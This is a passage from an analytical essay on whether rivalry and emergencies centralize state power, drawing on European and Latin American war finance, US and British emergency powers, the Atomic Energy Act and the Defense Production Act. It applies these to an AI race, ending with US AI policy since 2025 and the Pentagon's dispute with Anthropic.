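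In England, taxes per person rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages in 1500 to 15.5 days in the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire they fell from 1.7 days to 1.5. Across 17 states, a divided country had a 12.5 percent chance of its taxes falling from one fifty-year period to the next before 1650, and a 33 percent chance afterwards. For a cohesive country, the chance rose from zero to 12.5 percent.

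Gennaioli and Voth also looked at periods when a state's neighbours were often at war with one another or with third countries. This comes closer to measuring threat alone, although the state itself may also have been fighting. Before 1650, both cohesive and divided states in this position increased their taxes more slowly than average, by more than half a standard deviation. After 1650, cohesive states increased them slightly faster than average, while divided states still lagged by about half a standard deviation. The sample of states and periods is small, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data fit their theory, not proving cause and effect.

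Poland is a difficult case for advocates of strong blocking powers. Its assembly of nobles could act only unanimously, and attempts at reform failed there. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 percent of it by 1780, when neighbouring states were taking its territory. Those who argue that rivalry requires central control can fairly say that a country with too many veto players may become unable to defend them.

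But the model also predicts that where war is expensive and the country fairly cohesive, some rulers will accept stronger institutional limits on their power, because doing so can reduce resistance to central taxes. Gibler, by contrast, expects threatened leaders to remove such limits. Both predictions can hold if the outcome depends on whether leaders need people's money or only their consent. Leaders have to offer something in return for money, but frightened people may consent without getting anything in return.

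Competing at the frontier of AI is expensive, so the contest probably resembles European war after 1650 more than earlier European war. On this model, the leading countries would centralize and most others would stop trying to keep up. That conclusion assumes governments pay for the contest out of taxes.

### Paraguay and Argentina after 1870

Taxes and offices created for a contest may not last. In *Bringing War Back in* (2021), Schenoni argues that preparing for war builds the state, but that victory or defeat determines whether the growth lasts. During a war, politicians who favour a strong central government get their way, and provincial leaders go along reluctantly. After a victory, those politicians have great prestige, and their opponents risk looking like traitors unless they accept the larger state. After a defeat, people blame the government and the army, and provincial leaders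 who opposed the war take power and dismantle what it created.

Latin America is a useful place to test how war affects states because the states that lost wars there survived. In Europe many defeated states disappeared, so comparing the survivors introduces selection bias that can make war look better for states than it was.

Schenoni used yearly data on 18 Latin American countries from 1865 to 1913 to compare how countries changed after losing a war with how the others changed over the same years. Defeated countries had 1,719 fewer miles of railway than they would otherwise have had (the average country had 2,025 miles in 1900). Their revenue per person was about 41 percent lower. (The article gives 70 percent, but its estimate of −0.533 for the logarithm of revenue corresponds to 41.) Adjusting for differences such as exports, army size and urbanization reduced the gaps to 391 miles and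 about 17 percent.

The most cautious version of the analysis also accounts for each country's revenue in the previous year and finds a loss of only 2 percent. This contradicts the other versions less than it seems to, because most of one year's loss carries over into the next, so a repeated loss of 2 percent eventually adds up to about 16 percent. *Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) reports that the damage lasted more than two decades.

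Paraguay had one of the strongest governments in the region before its war with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. The state owned 90 percent of the land, controlled 80 percent of trade and was severely repressive. Its foundry made cannon, rails and a steam locomotive. When Brazilian ships pushed up its rivers, Paraguay built a shipyard and fortresses, so the threat had strengthened the state before any fighting began. Argentina, meanwhile, was badly divided, and in 1859 the rulers of Buenos Aires still rejected the country's constitution.

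War began at the end of 1864. Paraguay's army of about 40,000 was at first larger than those of its three enemies combined, and the allies nearly gave up after losing the battle of Curupaití in 1866. That defeat encouraged provincial leaders in Argentina to rebel, and fighting them took up half of the Argentine army. The fall of the Paraguayan fortress of Humaitá in 1868 in effect decided the war.

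In Paraguay, the victors broke up the army and destroyed the river defences. The army had once numbered 70,000 and later had only 2,500 soldiers, yet their pay took a fifth of the national budget. Leading families competed for the support of the occupying forces. When the occupiers began to leave in 1876, assassins killed the president, a former president and a leading candidate for the office. The government sold off most of the public land under laws passed in 1883 and 1885. The two parties that eventually emerged fought each other bitterly, but both wanted a minimal state.

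In Argentina, central and provincial leaders agreed on a president in 1868 and completed the country's first peaceful transfer of the office. The national army later defeated the province of Buenos Aires, and the government abolished the provincial militias. By the end of the century Argentina had a dense railway network and twice Paraguay's literacy rate. Victory had settled how strong the central state would be, and nobody in the main parties still questioned it. But who could restrain the state remained unsettled, and a single party governed until 1916 while its opponents fought for free and fair elections.

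Paraguay's losses in the war were severe enough that they might explain its decline without any political cause. Schenoni answers, in a book also called *Bringing War Back In*, that the two countries diverged mostly over the following decades, not during the war or immediately after it. That is reasonable, but a devastated population can also hold a country back for decades. The statistical comparison includes only six defeated countries, and its data begin in 1865, after Paraguay had gone to war.

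Germany and Japan recovered after 1945 despite total defeat. Schenoni says this was because the Cold War soon put them on the front line and the United States helped them rebuild. If so, a new threat can restore a state even when defeat has discredited it. But the explanation comes after the fact, and American help may have mattered more than the threat.

A rivalry without war has no battle like Humaitá to settle the argument at home. If Schenoni is right, the powers a government takes for an AI race would stay provisional until the public had reason to think those powers had worked or failed. A spectacular failure, such as a rival stealing a model from a heavily guarded government project, might discredit central control much as defeat did in Paraguay. Without a clear result, officials could keep the powers only by persuading people that the danger continued.

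### Who pays for the contest

Schenoni was responding to scholars who doubt that war built states in Latin America. The best known is Miguel Centeno, whose article *Blood and Debt* (1997) examined 11 countries in the region. He found that the political effects of war depended on whether outside money was available, how developed a country's institutions already were, and which social classes supported the state. Centeno distinguishes total wars, which transform a whole society, from the limited wars that Latin American countries fought. Governments usually paid for limited wars by borrowing, so they ended up with debts instead of better tax offices.

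Schenoni replies that these wars were not small by the standards of the time. Between 1820 and 1914, the average international war in Latin America killed 1.23 percent of the population, compared with 0.29 percent in Europe. He thinks Centeno's description fits the twentieth century better. That description also fits the AI rivalry, which has so far required very little of most citizens.

A government that borrows can still build a tax system. Poast (2015), in *Central Banks at War*, cites a finding that 93 percent of states have borrowed at least something to pay for war. How they repay matters more. Queralt, in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, studied wars around the world since 1816. A government that pays for war with taxes learns to assess people's wealth and check that they comply. Taxpayers may also gain a share of power, which makes them more willing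 to keep paying after the war. Foreign loans do not have these lasting effects if the government stops repaying and its lenders then forgive the debt or accept something other than tax revenue. During Peru's war with Chile, for example, its new ruler handed the national railways to foreign holders of Peruvian debt.

Schenoni disputes how often this happened. In Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, he reports that conflicts between Latin American states before 1913 either had no effect on foreign loans and tariff revenue or reduced them. Currencies lost value instead, which worked as a hidden tax. Coups and civil wars were twice as likely in the context of an international war, which suggests that ordinary people felt the cost. Even so, inflation requires much less administration than an income tax and doesn't require a vote.

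Private investment in AI could interrupt the process at the same point. If investors pay for data centres and models because they expect a profit, a government can compete with a foreign rival without raising taxes, hiring people to collect them or bargaining with taxpayers. Suppose keeping up costs $500 billion a year. If the government paid for all of it, Congress could refuse the money or attach conditions. If investors paid $480 billion and the government bought $20 billion of services, Congress could withhold only 4 percent of the total.

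Some of the power that taxpayers once gained would then go to companies and their investors, who would decide what to build and on what terms to help the state. In return for their help, a government could offer permits, electricity, export licences or lighter regulation instead of tax revenue. As in Peru's bargain over its railways, the state would give up something of value without strengthening its own administration.

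The comparison with foreign loans has limits. AI investors are not lending to the government, and it can still tax and regulate their companies. The United States also already has a large tax administration, built partly for earlier wars, so the American state would remain strong even if a privately funded race did not make it stronger. Governments can also build administrations for purposes other than tax collection, such as controlling chip exports, which requires officials who can trace shipments and investigate buyers. That work would strengthen the executive without giving taxpayers anything to bargain with.

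The arrangement may also be temporary. If disappointing profits led investors to stop paying, a government that feared its rival might pay instead. It would then need much more tax revenue, and Congress would be in a stronger position to demand conditions.

### How to test this for AI

Researchers could test directly whether blocking powers shrink as the perceived threat from foreign AI rises. They could count the bodies that can stop or delay an executive decision about AI, such as a legislature, court, regional government or independent regulator, and compare countries exposed to the race with similar countries that mostly buy their AI from abroad. If the average fell from 5 to 4 in exposed countries and from 5 to 4.6 in the others, the race could explain about 0.6 of the one-body drop in exposed countries. The remaining 0.4 would have some other cause, because countries outside the race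 lost that much too.

The comparison would be fair only if the two groups had been changing in similar ways before the threat rose. Leaders' speeches would be a poor measure of the threat, since leaders who want more power have a reason to exaggerate it. An unexpected advance by a foreign lab would be a better measure, because leaders at home did not choose its timing.

The United States and China are the only countries leading in AI, and many other things affect the centralization of power in both, so it would help to also compare policies within each country. If a president gained control over AI but not over farm policy, competition over AI would be a likely cause. Equal gains in both would be harder to interpret. They might come from something unrelated to AI, or a leader might have used the foreign threat to weaken institutions that block all kinds of policy, as Gibler's theory predicts.

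Researchers should also record who funds AI. If blocking powers survived where legislatures had to fund it from taxes and shrank where investors funded it, that would support the argument that rulers accept limits when they need people's money. If blocking powers shrank just as much in countries that weren't competing over AI, the rivalry would be a poor explanation for the change.

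## Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

Supporters of a government-led AI project often present it as temporary. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects civilian uses of AI to return to private companies once the danger has passed. Past emergencies give mixed evidence on whether governments keep such promises. The United States ended most of its wartime price controls fourteen months after Japan surrendered, but a law from the Korean War still lets the president require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's.

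### The displacement effect and the ratchet

In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman tried to explain why public spending had grown in steps. They argued that in quiet times people have a fairly stable idea of how much tax is tolerable, which limits what politicians can spend. A major war makes much heavier taxes acceptable. When it ends, people have become used to paying them, and the government can move some of the money to civilian purposes. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

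In Britain, power moved from towns and counties to the national government. Local authorities accounted for roughly half of public spending before the First World War and about a quarter by the 1950s.

The American economic historian Robert Higgs developed the better-known version, the ratchet effect, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his account, government grows at its normal pace, expands quickly in a crisis, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. Higgs cared more about authority than about spending. A government that drafts soldiers at low pay, or orders a factory to sell at a fixed price, can take a great deal from people without it appearing in the budget. He thought governments preferred such methods in a crisis because they hide the cost.

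Higgs gave several reasons why the retreat is incomplete. Some officials and businesses benefit from the new arrangements and defend them. Courts that have approved a power once can approve it again. People also change their minds about what a government may properly do, especially if the country wins.

His definition makes the ratchet hard to measure, because nobody can observe how large a government would have been without the crisis. Suppose a government spends 10 percent of national output before a six-year war and 13 percent afterwards. If its share was already growing by a quarter of a percentage point a year, it would have reached 11.5 percent anyway, and the war accounts for only half of the increase.

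### What happened to spending

The figures below are rounded shares of national output. They come mainly from official American budget statistics and from Peacock and Wiseman, whose British figures include local government.

| | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government, First World War | 1.5% (1916) | 23% (1919) | 3% (1925) |
| US federal government, Second World War | 10% (1940) | 43% (1944) | 11% (1948) |
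| US federal government, Korean War | 15% (1950) | 20% (1953) | 16% (1956) |
| Britain, First World War | 12% (1913) | about 50% | 26% (1920) |
| Britain, Second World War | 30% (1938) | over 60% | 39% (1950) |

Britain fits the theory well, but the United States after the Second World War fits it badly. By 1948 federal spending had fallen almost to its pre-war share of the economy, and more than a third of what remained went to veterans and interest on the debt. Spending rose again as the Cold War began, and much of what looks left over from the Second World War was a response to the Soviet Union. An emergency budget may therefore shrink quite far if no new rival appears.

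The tax system shrank much less. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct the tax from wages, as they still do. When the Cold War began, the government already had the means to pay for it.

Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested the theory more formally in *War Making and State Making* (1985). They used long records from Britain, the United States, France and Japan to estimate whether each war changed government spending and revenue temporarily or permanently. The largest wars, such as the two world wars, tended to cause permanent increases, while the effects of smaller wars mostly faded.

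Later work on taxes supports this. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than others did. The top American rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, then fell to 25 percent in 1925, so most but not all of the increase disappeared.

This evidence suggests that a rivalry that requires little of most citizens would have little lasting effect on the budget. It could still have a lasting effect on the law. Higgs worried about this kind of government growth, which spending figures don't measure.

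### Powers that lapsed

The War Industries Board decided which American factories got steel, coal and railway space during the First World War, and in what order. The financier Bernard Baruch chaired it from March 1918, and many of its staff were businessmen on loan from their companies. The board had no statute of its own and relied on the president's war powers. President Wilson closed it on January 1, 1919, less than two months after the armistice.

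In 1933, however, President Roosevelt revived the idea by setting up the National Recovery Administration, which supervised industry codes on prices and wages. He chose Hugh Johnson, who had represented the army on the War Industries Board, to lead it. Higgs counts such revivals as part of the ratchet, because a power that worked once, or seemed to, is easier to propose again.

Price controls ended after a public fight. The law behind them expired in June 1946, after President Truman vetoed a weak extension, and prices jumped. Congress restored some controls in July. Cattle farmers then kept their animals off the market, and beef disappeared from shops. The National Association of Manufacturers spent about $3 million that year campaigning against controls. In November the Republicans won both houses of Congress, and within days Truman ended nearly all remaining controls. Rent control lasted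 longer, probably because millions of tenants wanted to keep it.

Britain kept identity cards for almost seven years after the Second World War. The government introduced them in 1939 for conscription, rationing and national security. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the identity register by 1950. That December, a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman who had stopped him. Willcock lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for using a wartime law in this way. A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952.

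### Powers that stayed

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 was meant to restrain presidents. A Senate committee had found in 1973 that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they activated about 470 provisions of law. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The 1977 act lets a president who declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat freeze property and block transactions.

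President Carter first used the 1977 act in November 1979, against Iran, and his successors renewed that emergency every year for more than four decades. Presidents have since declared dozens of others. Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote in both houses, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

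Presidents have even used the act to keep another law's rules in force after it expired. The main statute on export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents maintained the controls by declaring the lapse itself an emergency until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. Today's limits on chip sales to China grew out of that system. The controls affected companies and foreign governments, but most American voters had no reason to notice them.

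Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire in 2005, but in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the evidence, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Another surveillance law, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

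Evangelista (2025), in *It Can Happen Here*, argues that the powers presidents gained after 2001 outlasted the large wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and were then used for domestic purposes. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks, received another $170.7 billion in July 2025, much of it for immigration enforcement. Prosecutors have also used terrorism laws against environmental activists who damaged property without hurting anyone. These examples show that the powers could be put to new uses, but not how much the wars contributed to those uses, since a president determined to deport more people could also have relied on older immigration laws.

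*How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) summarizes two opposing views, both from the same issue of the journal *Dædalus*, of how war affects the balance between branches of government. The legal scholar Harold Hongju Koh thinks a constant sense of threat has given presidents more reason to act alone, Congress more reason to go along and courts more reason to defer. Stephen Rockwell, a political scientist, points out that the United States was almost continually at war in the nineteenth century, and that unelected officials ran these wars without destroying liberty. But many of those wars were against Indigenous peoples, who had little of that liberty.

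### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the American emergency law best suited to an AI race, and in 2026 the government threatened to use it against an AI company. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), a summary for Congress, traces it to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. The original law had seven groups of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four expire in 1953: requisitioning property, setting prices and wages, settling labour disputes, and controlling consumer and property loans. The other three became Titles I, III and VII of the current law.

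Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them first. The Defense Department places around 300,000 of these priority orders in a typical year. Suppose a chip supplier has promised all 10,000 of its available processors to a cloud company. If the government then places a priority order for 6,000, the supplier must deliver those first, and the cloud company gets 4,000 and waits for the rest. The law protects the supplier from liability for the delay. The government pays for what it takes and doesn't need to own any part of the supplier.

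The president can also control the distribution of a material across the whole civilian market, but only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship.

Title III provides money to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the main restraints. The president must first determine that certain conditions exist. Purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for a single shortfall require an act of Congress, while loans above that amount require only written notice. In a declared national emergency, the president can waive some of these requirements.

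Title VII lets competing companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law, if the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported that President Trump made such a finding in June 2026, citing limited capacity in the arms industry. AI labs could in principle use such an agreement to coordinate on security. Title VII also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order that made developers report on their largest AI models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power remained in the law.

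Almost everything in the act depends on the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 this meant mainly the armed forces, atomic energy and closely related work. Congress later added energy production, space, preparation for natural disasters, the protection of critical infrastructure and homeland security. Farber (2026) notes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the law now covers even renewable energy.

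Presidents of both parties have used this latitude. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to support clean energy. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas was critical to defence operations, and in October his administration put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. It had already set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $75 million for a coal export terminal, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The administration made several of the October announcements alongside Republican candidates in contested races. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) also announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

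Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the Defense Production Act has changed from a tool for war into a general-purpose means of economic intervention (Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*). That goes beyond Higgs's ratchet, in which the government shrinks at least a little after a crisis. The law lost its harshest powers in 1953, and the government then found new uses for the others.

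Defenders of the Defense Production Act can answer that Congress chose to keep it. Congress has renewed the law at least 53 times since 1950, about once every year and a half, and during the Covid pandemic some members complained that the first Trump administration was too slow to use it. A power that elected representatives keep renewing is hard to dismiss as a leftover. But most renewals only extend the law's expiration date, often inside a much larger bill, so they are weak evidence of whether members would vote for each new use of it.

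The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 2025 and came back into force in November. In December a defence bill extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The next extension was a single sentence in a stopgap spending law, between provisions on food aid and fees for testing toxic chemicals (Congressional Record, 2026). The House cleared the bill 370 to 48 on September 1, and it became law the next day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Most of the act's powers now expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no end date.

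In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a five-year renewal of the Defense Production Act. The bill would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents can declare a national emergency on their own authority, so this limit is weaker than it looks. The bill would also let purchases and subsidies exceed the threshold without an act of Congress, and raise the amount that the Defense Production Act's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion under the act for fiscal 2027, more than double the total of at least $13.1 billion that Congress has provided since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

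### What separated the powers that ended from those that lasted

An end date isn't enough to ensure that emergency powers lapse, since price controls and the Defense Production Act both had one. The table compares the cases on the points that seem to have mattered most, though some entries are matters of judgement.

| Power | End date | Cost that voters felt | Organized opponents | Secrecy | Outcome |
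|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | Tied to the war | Some | Few | Low | Ended in two months |
| Price controls | Yes | High | Strong | Low | Mostly ended in 14 months |
| British identity cards | Tied to the emergency | Moderate | Some | Low | Ended after almost seven years |
| Priority orders for defence | Yes, often extended | Low | Few | Low | Still in force |
| Economic emergencies | Yearly, but the president can renew | Low | Few | Low | Many still in force |
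| Bulk phone records | Yes, extended | Low until the leak | Strong after the leak | High | Ended two years after the leak |

Two comparisons are especially useful because they hold many other things constant. The first is between the price controls and the priority orders of the Korean War, which came from the same act and were both due to expire in the first half of 1953. Voters noticed price controls whenever they shopped, and Congress let them expire. It kept the priority orders, which mostly inconvenienced companies that also sold to the government. The second comparison is between the periods before and after the 2013 leak about phone records, when the law stayed the same but the public's knowledge of it changed. Surveillance already had opponents before the leak, but they could not campaign against a programme they could not prove existed.

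An end date on emergency powers gives opponents an occasion to act, but this helps only if opponents exist and know what the government is doing. Those conditions may not hold for AI. Priority access to chips, secret tests of models and controls on foreign customers would do most voters no harm that they could see. The labs are the obvious opponents, but a lab with large government contracts might prefer to keep the arrangement.

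The six cases suggest that the powers most useful in an AI race are the kind that tends to last. But six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them come from two countries that remained democracies.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress once gave the US government a near-complete monopoly on a new technology when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, a year after Hiroshima. Many Manhattan Project scientists had campaigned against an earlier bill that would have given the armed forces more control. The law put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. The president appointed its five members, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the commission.

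The commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Private companies could not own any of it, or the plants that made it, apart from small research facilities. They needed a licence to trade in mined uranium ore. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material, and the government cancelled existing patents of this kind and paid compensation. Companies still did much of the work, but as contractors in government-owned plants. The commission took over from the army at the start of 1947 with about 4,000 government workers and almost 38,000 contractor employees.

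This was centralization in all three senses. One developer controlled the technology, the national government owned it, and within the government an executive agency ran it. Congress had more control than it did during the war, when most members did not know the project existed. But secrecy still left nearly all of them dependent on the joint committee.

The most unusual part of the 1946 act made a category of information secret without the usual decision by an official to classify it. This category, "restricted data", covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and stayed secret unless the commission decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers call this "born secret". Read literally, the act applied even to the discoveries of a physicist who worked alone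 and had never seen a government document. The penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to harm the United States could be death.

Secrecy applied to allies as well. The act barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and their government felt betrayed. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The Soviet Union, with the help of its spies, had already tested one in 1949. The American government's monopoly at home did not stop other countries from building the bomb, though it may have delayed some of them.

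In 1954 Congress loosened the law considerably. Companies could now own reactors and hold fissionable material under licence, though the government owned the material until 1964. They could patent civilian inventions and apply for access to restricted data, and the government could share more with allies. Rivalry was one reason for the change. Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations, and many Americans feared that a government monopoly would leave their country behind. Competition with a foreign power can therefore become an argument for dispersing a technology, as advocates of dispersed power hope, once the government cares about its commercial uses as well as its military ones.

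The government kept control of nuclear weapons, and it kept the "born secret" rule on knowledge about them. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar material. The "born secret" rule is still law 80 years after Congress first passed it.

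A government monopoly on AI would be harder to build than the one on nuclear technology. In 1946 the US government already owned nearly all the plants, material and secrets, so Congress only had to stop others from entering. AI began in private companies and universities, which have published much of how it works, and more than a billion people use it. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissionable material because they are scarce and few companies make them, but millions are already in private data centres.

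A rule like "born secret" would also reach much further if a government applied it to AI. A student who found a more efficient way to train models might break the law by telling a classmate. Researchers would struggle to know which ideas were forbidden, since the same method might improve both a medical model and a weapon. Yet a government that set up an AI monopoly to keep a rival from catching up would probably have to start by making methods secret. The atomic precedent suggests that this secrecy would be the last part of the monopoly to end.

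### Emergencies and democratic decline

Other democracies have fared worse under emergencies than the United States and Britain did. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

That is a relative risk, which can sound more alarming than it is. If the chance of decline in an ordinary year were 4 percent, an emergency would raise it to 7 percent, and most emergency years would still pass without a decline. On these invented figures, though, the chance of at least one decline in ten years would be about 34 percent without an emergency and 52 percent under a permanent one.

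It is harder to tell whether the emergencies caused the decline. A coup attempt or a wave of terrorism can lead to a state of emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already wants more power may declare an emergency as a convenient way to get it, and might have found another way without emergency powers. In either case, democracy would decline more often in countries with emergencies even if emergency powers did no harm.

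Turkey's government declared a state of emergency in July 2016, after part of the army tried to seize power. While the emergency was in force, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and held a referendum on a stronger presidency. When the emergency ended in 2018, parliament wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The coup attempt was real, but Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before it, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the emergency caused.

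France moved some emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, two years after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and remained a democracy. In India, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. She called an election in 1977 and lost, and the new parliament made emergencies harder to declare. These cases suggest that much depends on whether elections, courts and parties can still reverse what a leader has done.

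An AI race might lead to an emergency in a country whose leader had no plan to weaken democracy, so the effects of the emergency powers would not reflect such a plan. But the race would also give the leader better tools for surveillance and persuasion during the emergency. Voters and officials have reversed earlier emergencies, but these tools might make that harder.

### What would end an AI emergency

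A war usually has an end that everyone can recognize. In 1918 and 1945 the enemy surrendered or signed an armistice, the soldiers came home, and people who wanted their old freedoms back could point to the date. The legal end often came later. The United States did not formally end its state of war with Germany until 1951, and the emergency that Truman declared over Korea in 1950 remained in force until 1978. But once a war was plainly over, officials who wanted to keep wartime powers had to explain why.

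The campaign against terrorism after 2001 had no clear end. Congress set no end date when it authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had helped them, and presidents of both parties later used this authority against groups that did not exist in 2001. An AI emergency would probably resemble this campaign more than either world war.

The emergency might end when a country builds AGI first, the stated aim of the Manhattan Project-style program that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. But people disagree about what counts as AGI, and a country that had it would still want to improve it and guard it from theft. Success might bring more demands for secrecy and central control, as the first atomic bombs did.

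A secure lead over China would not settle whether the emergency was over, since China could still catch up and outsiders could not easily confirm how large the lead was.

The emergency might also end with proof that people can control very capable AI. That would reduce the fear of accidents, but it would make AI more useful as a weapon and so might intensify the rivalry. A verifiable agreement with China comes closest to an armistice, since it would have a date and a text. Even then, a government could argue that it still needed its emergency powers to watch for cheating.

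Nobody has yet proposed an end point that avoids these problems and that both supporters and opponents of central control accept. Until someone does, officials with access to secret intelligence about the rival's progress will decide when the emergency is over, and they may be the same people who would lose their powers by ending it. In 1946, by contrast, American shoppers could see for themselves that the war had ended and that there was no beef.

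## What rivalry has centralized since 2025

Since 2025 the US government has gained a good deal of power over AI without merging the labs or needing a new law from Congress. Most of that power has moved from companies and state governments to the president and agencies that answer to the president. Officials cited the race with China to justify some of the measures behind this shift, but they gave other reasons for several of the strongest ones. In China the Communist Party already had extensive control over technology companies before the AI race began, so the race can explain only the control the party has added since.

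### The Genesis Mission and the order against state laws

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order put the secretary of energy in charge of building a single research platform from the department's supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models. Scientists would use the platform to speed up work in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The stated reason was a race for global technology dominance. Within a month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed agreements to take part.

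The order resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its urgency. It provided no new money, so the mission depends on what Congress appropriates, and it did not give the government command of any private lab. It moved power mainly within the executive branch, from separate laboratories and agencies to the leadership of the Energy Department. Although officials made a wartime comparison more openly here than anywhere else, the order has taken very little power from anyone outside the government.

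Trump's order of December 11, 2025, against state AI laws took more power from the states. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. The order again gave rivalry as the reason, describing a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

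A president can't repeal a state law by order, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress later left a similar ban out of its annual defence bill. Trump was therefore using lawsuits and grant conditions to pursue what Congress had declined to enact. Governors of both parties objected. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national law, but Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

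This order was meant to reduce government control over AI companies, but it also shifted power from the states to the national government and from Congress to the president. Someone who looked only at how tightly the government regulates AI would miss this centralization.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts how the relationship broke down. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough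 for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the emergency law behind the government's priority orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

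Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Both men complained that a private company was trying to dictate how the armed forces fight, and neither mentioned China.

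The formal designations did rest on laws that Congress had passed with hostile outsiders in mind. A 2010 law lets the secretary keep suppliers out of national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. Congress passed it because global supply chains had left the Pentagon open to attack, and the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A 2018 law defines the threat more broadly, so that the saboteur can be "any person". Rivalry can therefore centralize power years after Congress acts, when officials use a tool meant for foreign enemies in a dispute with a San Francisco company.

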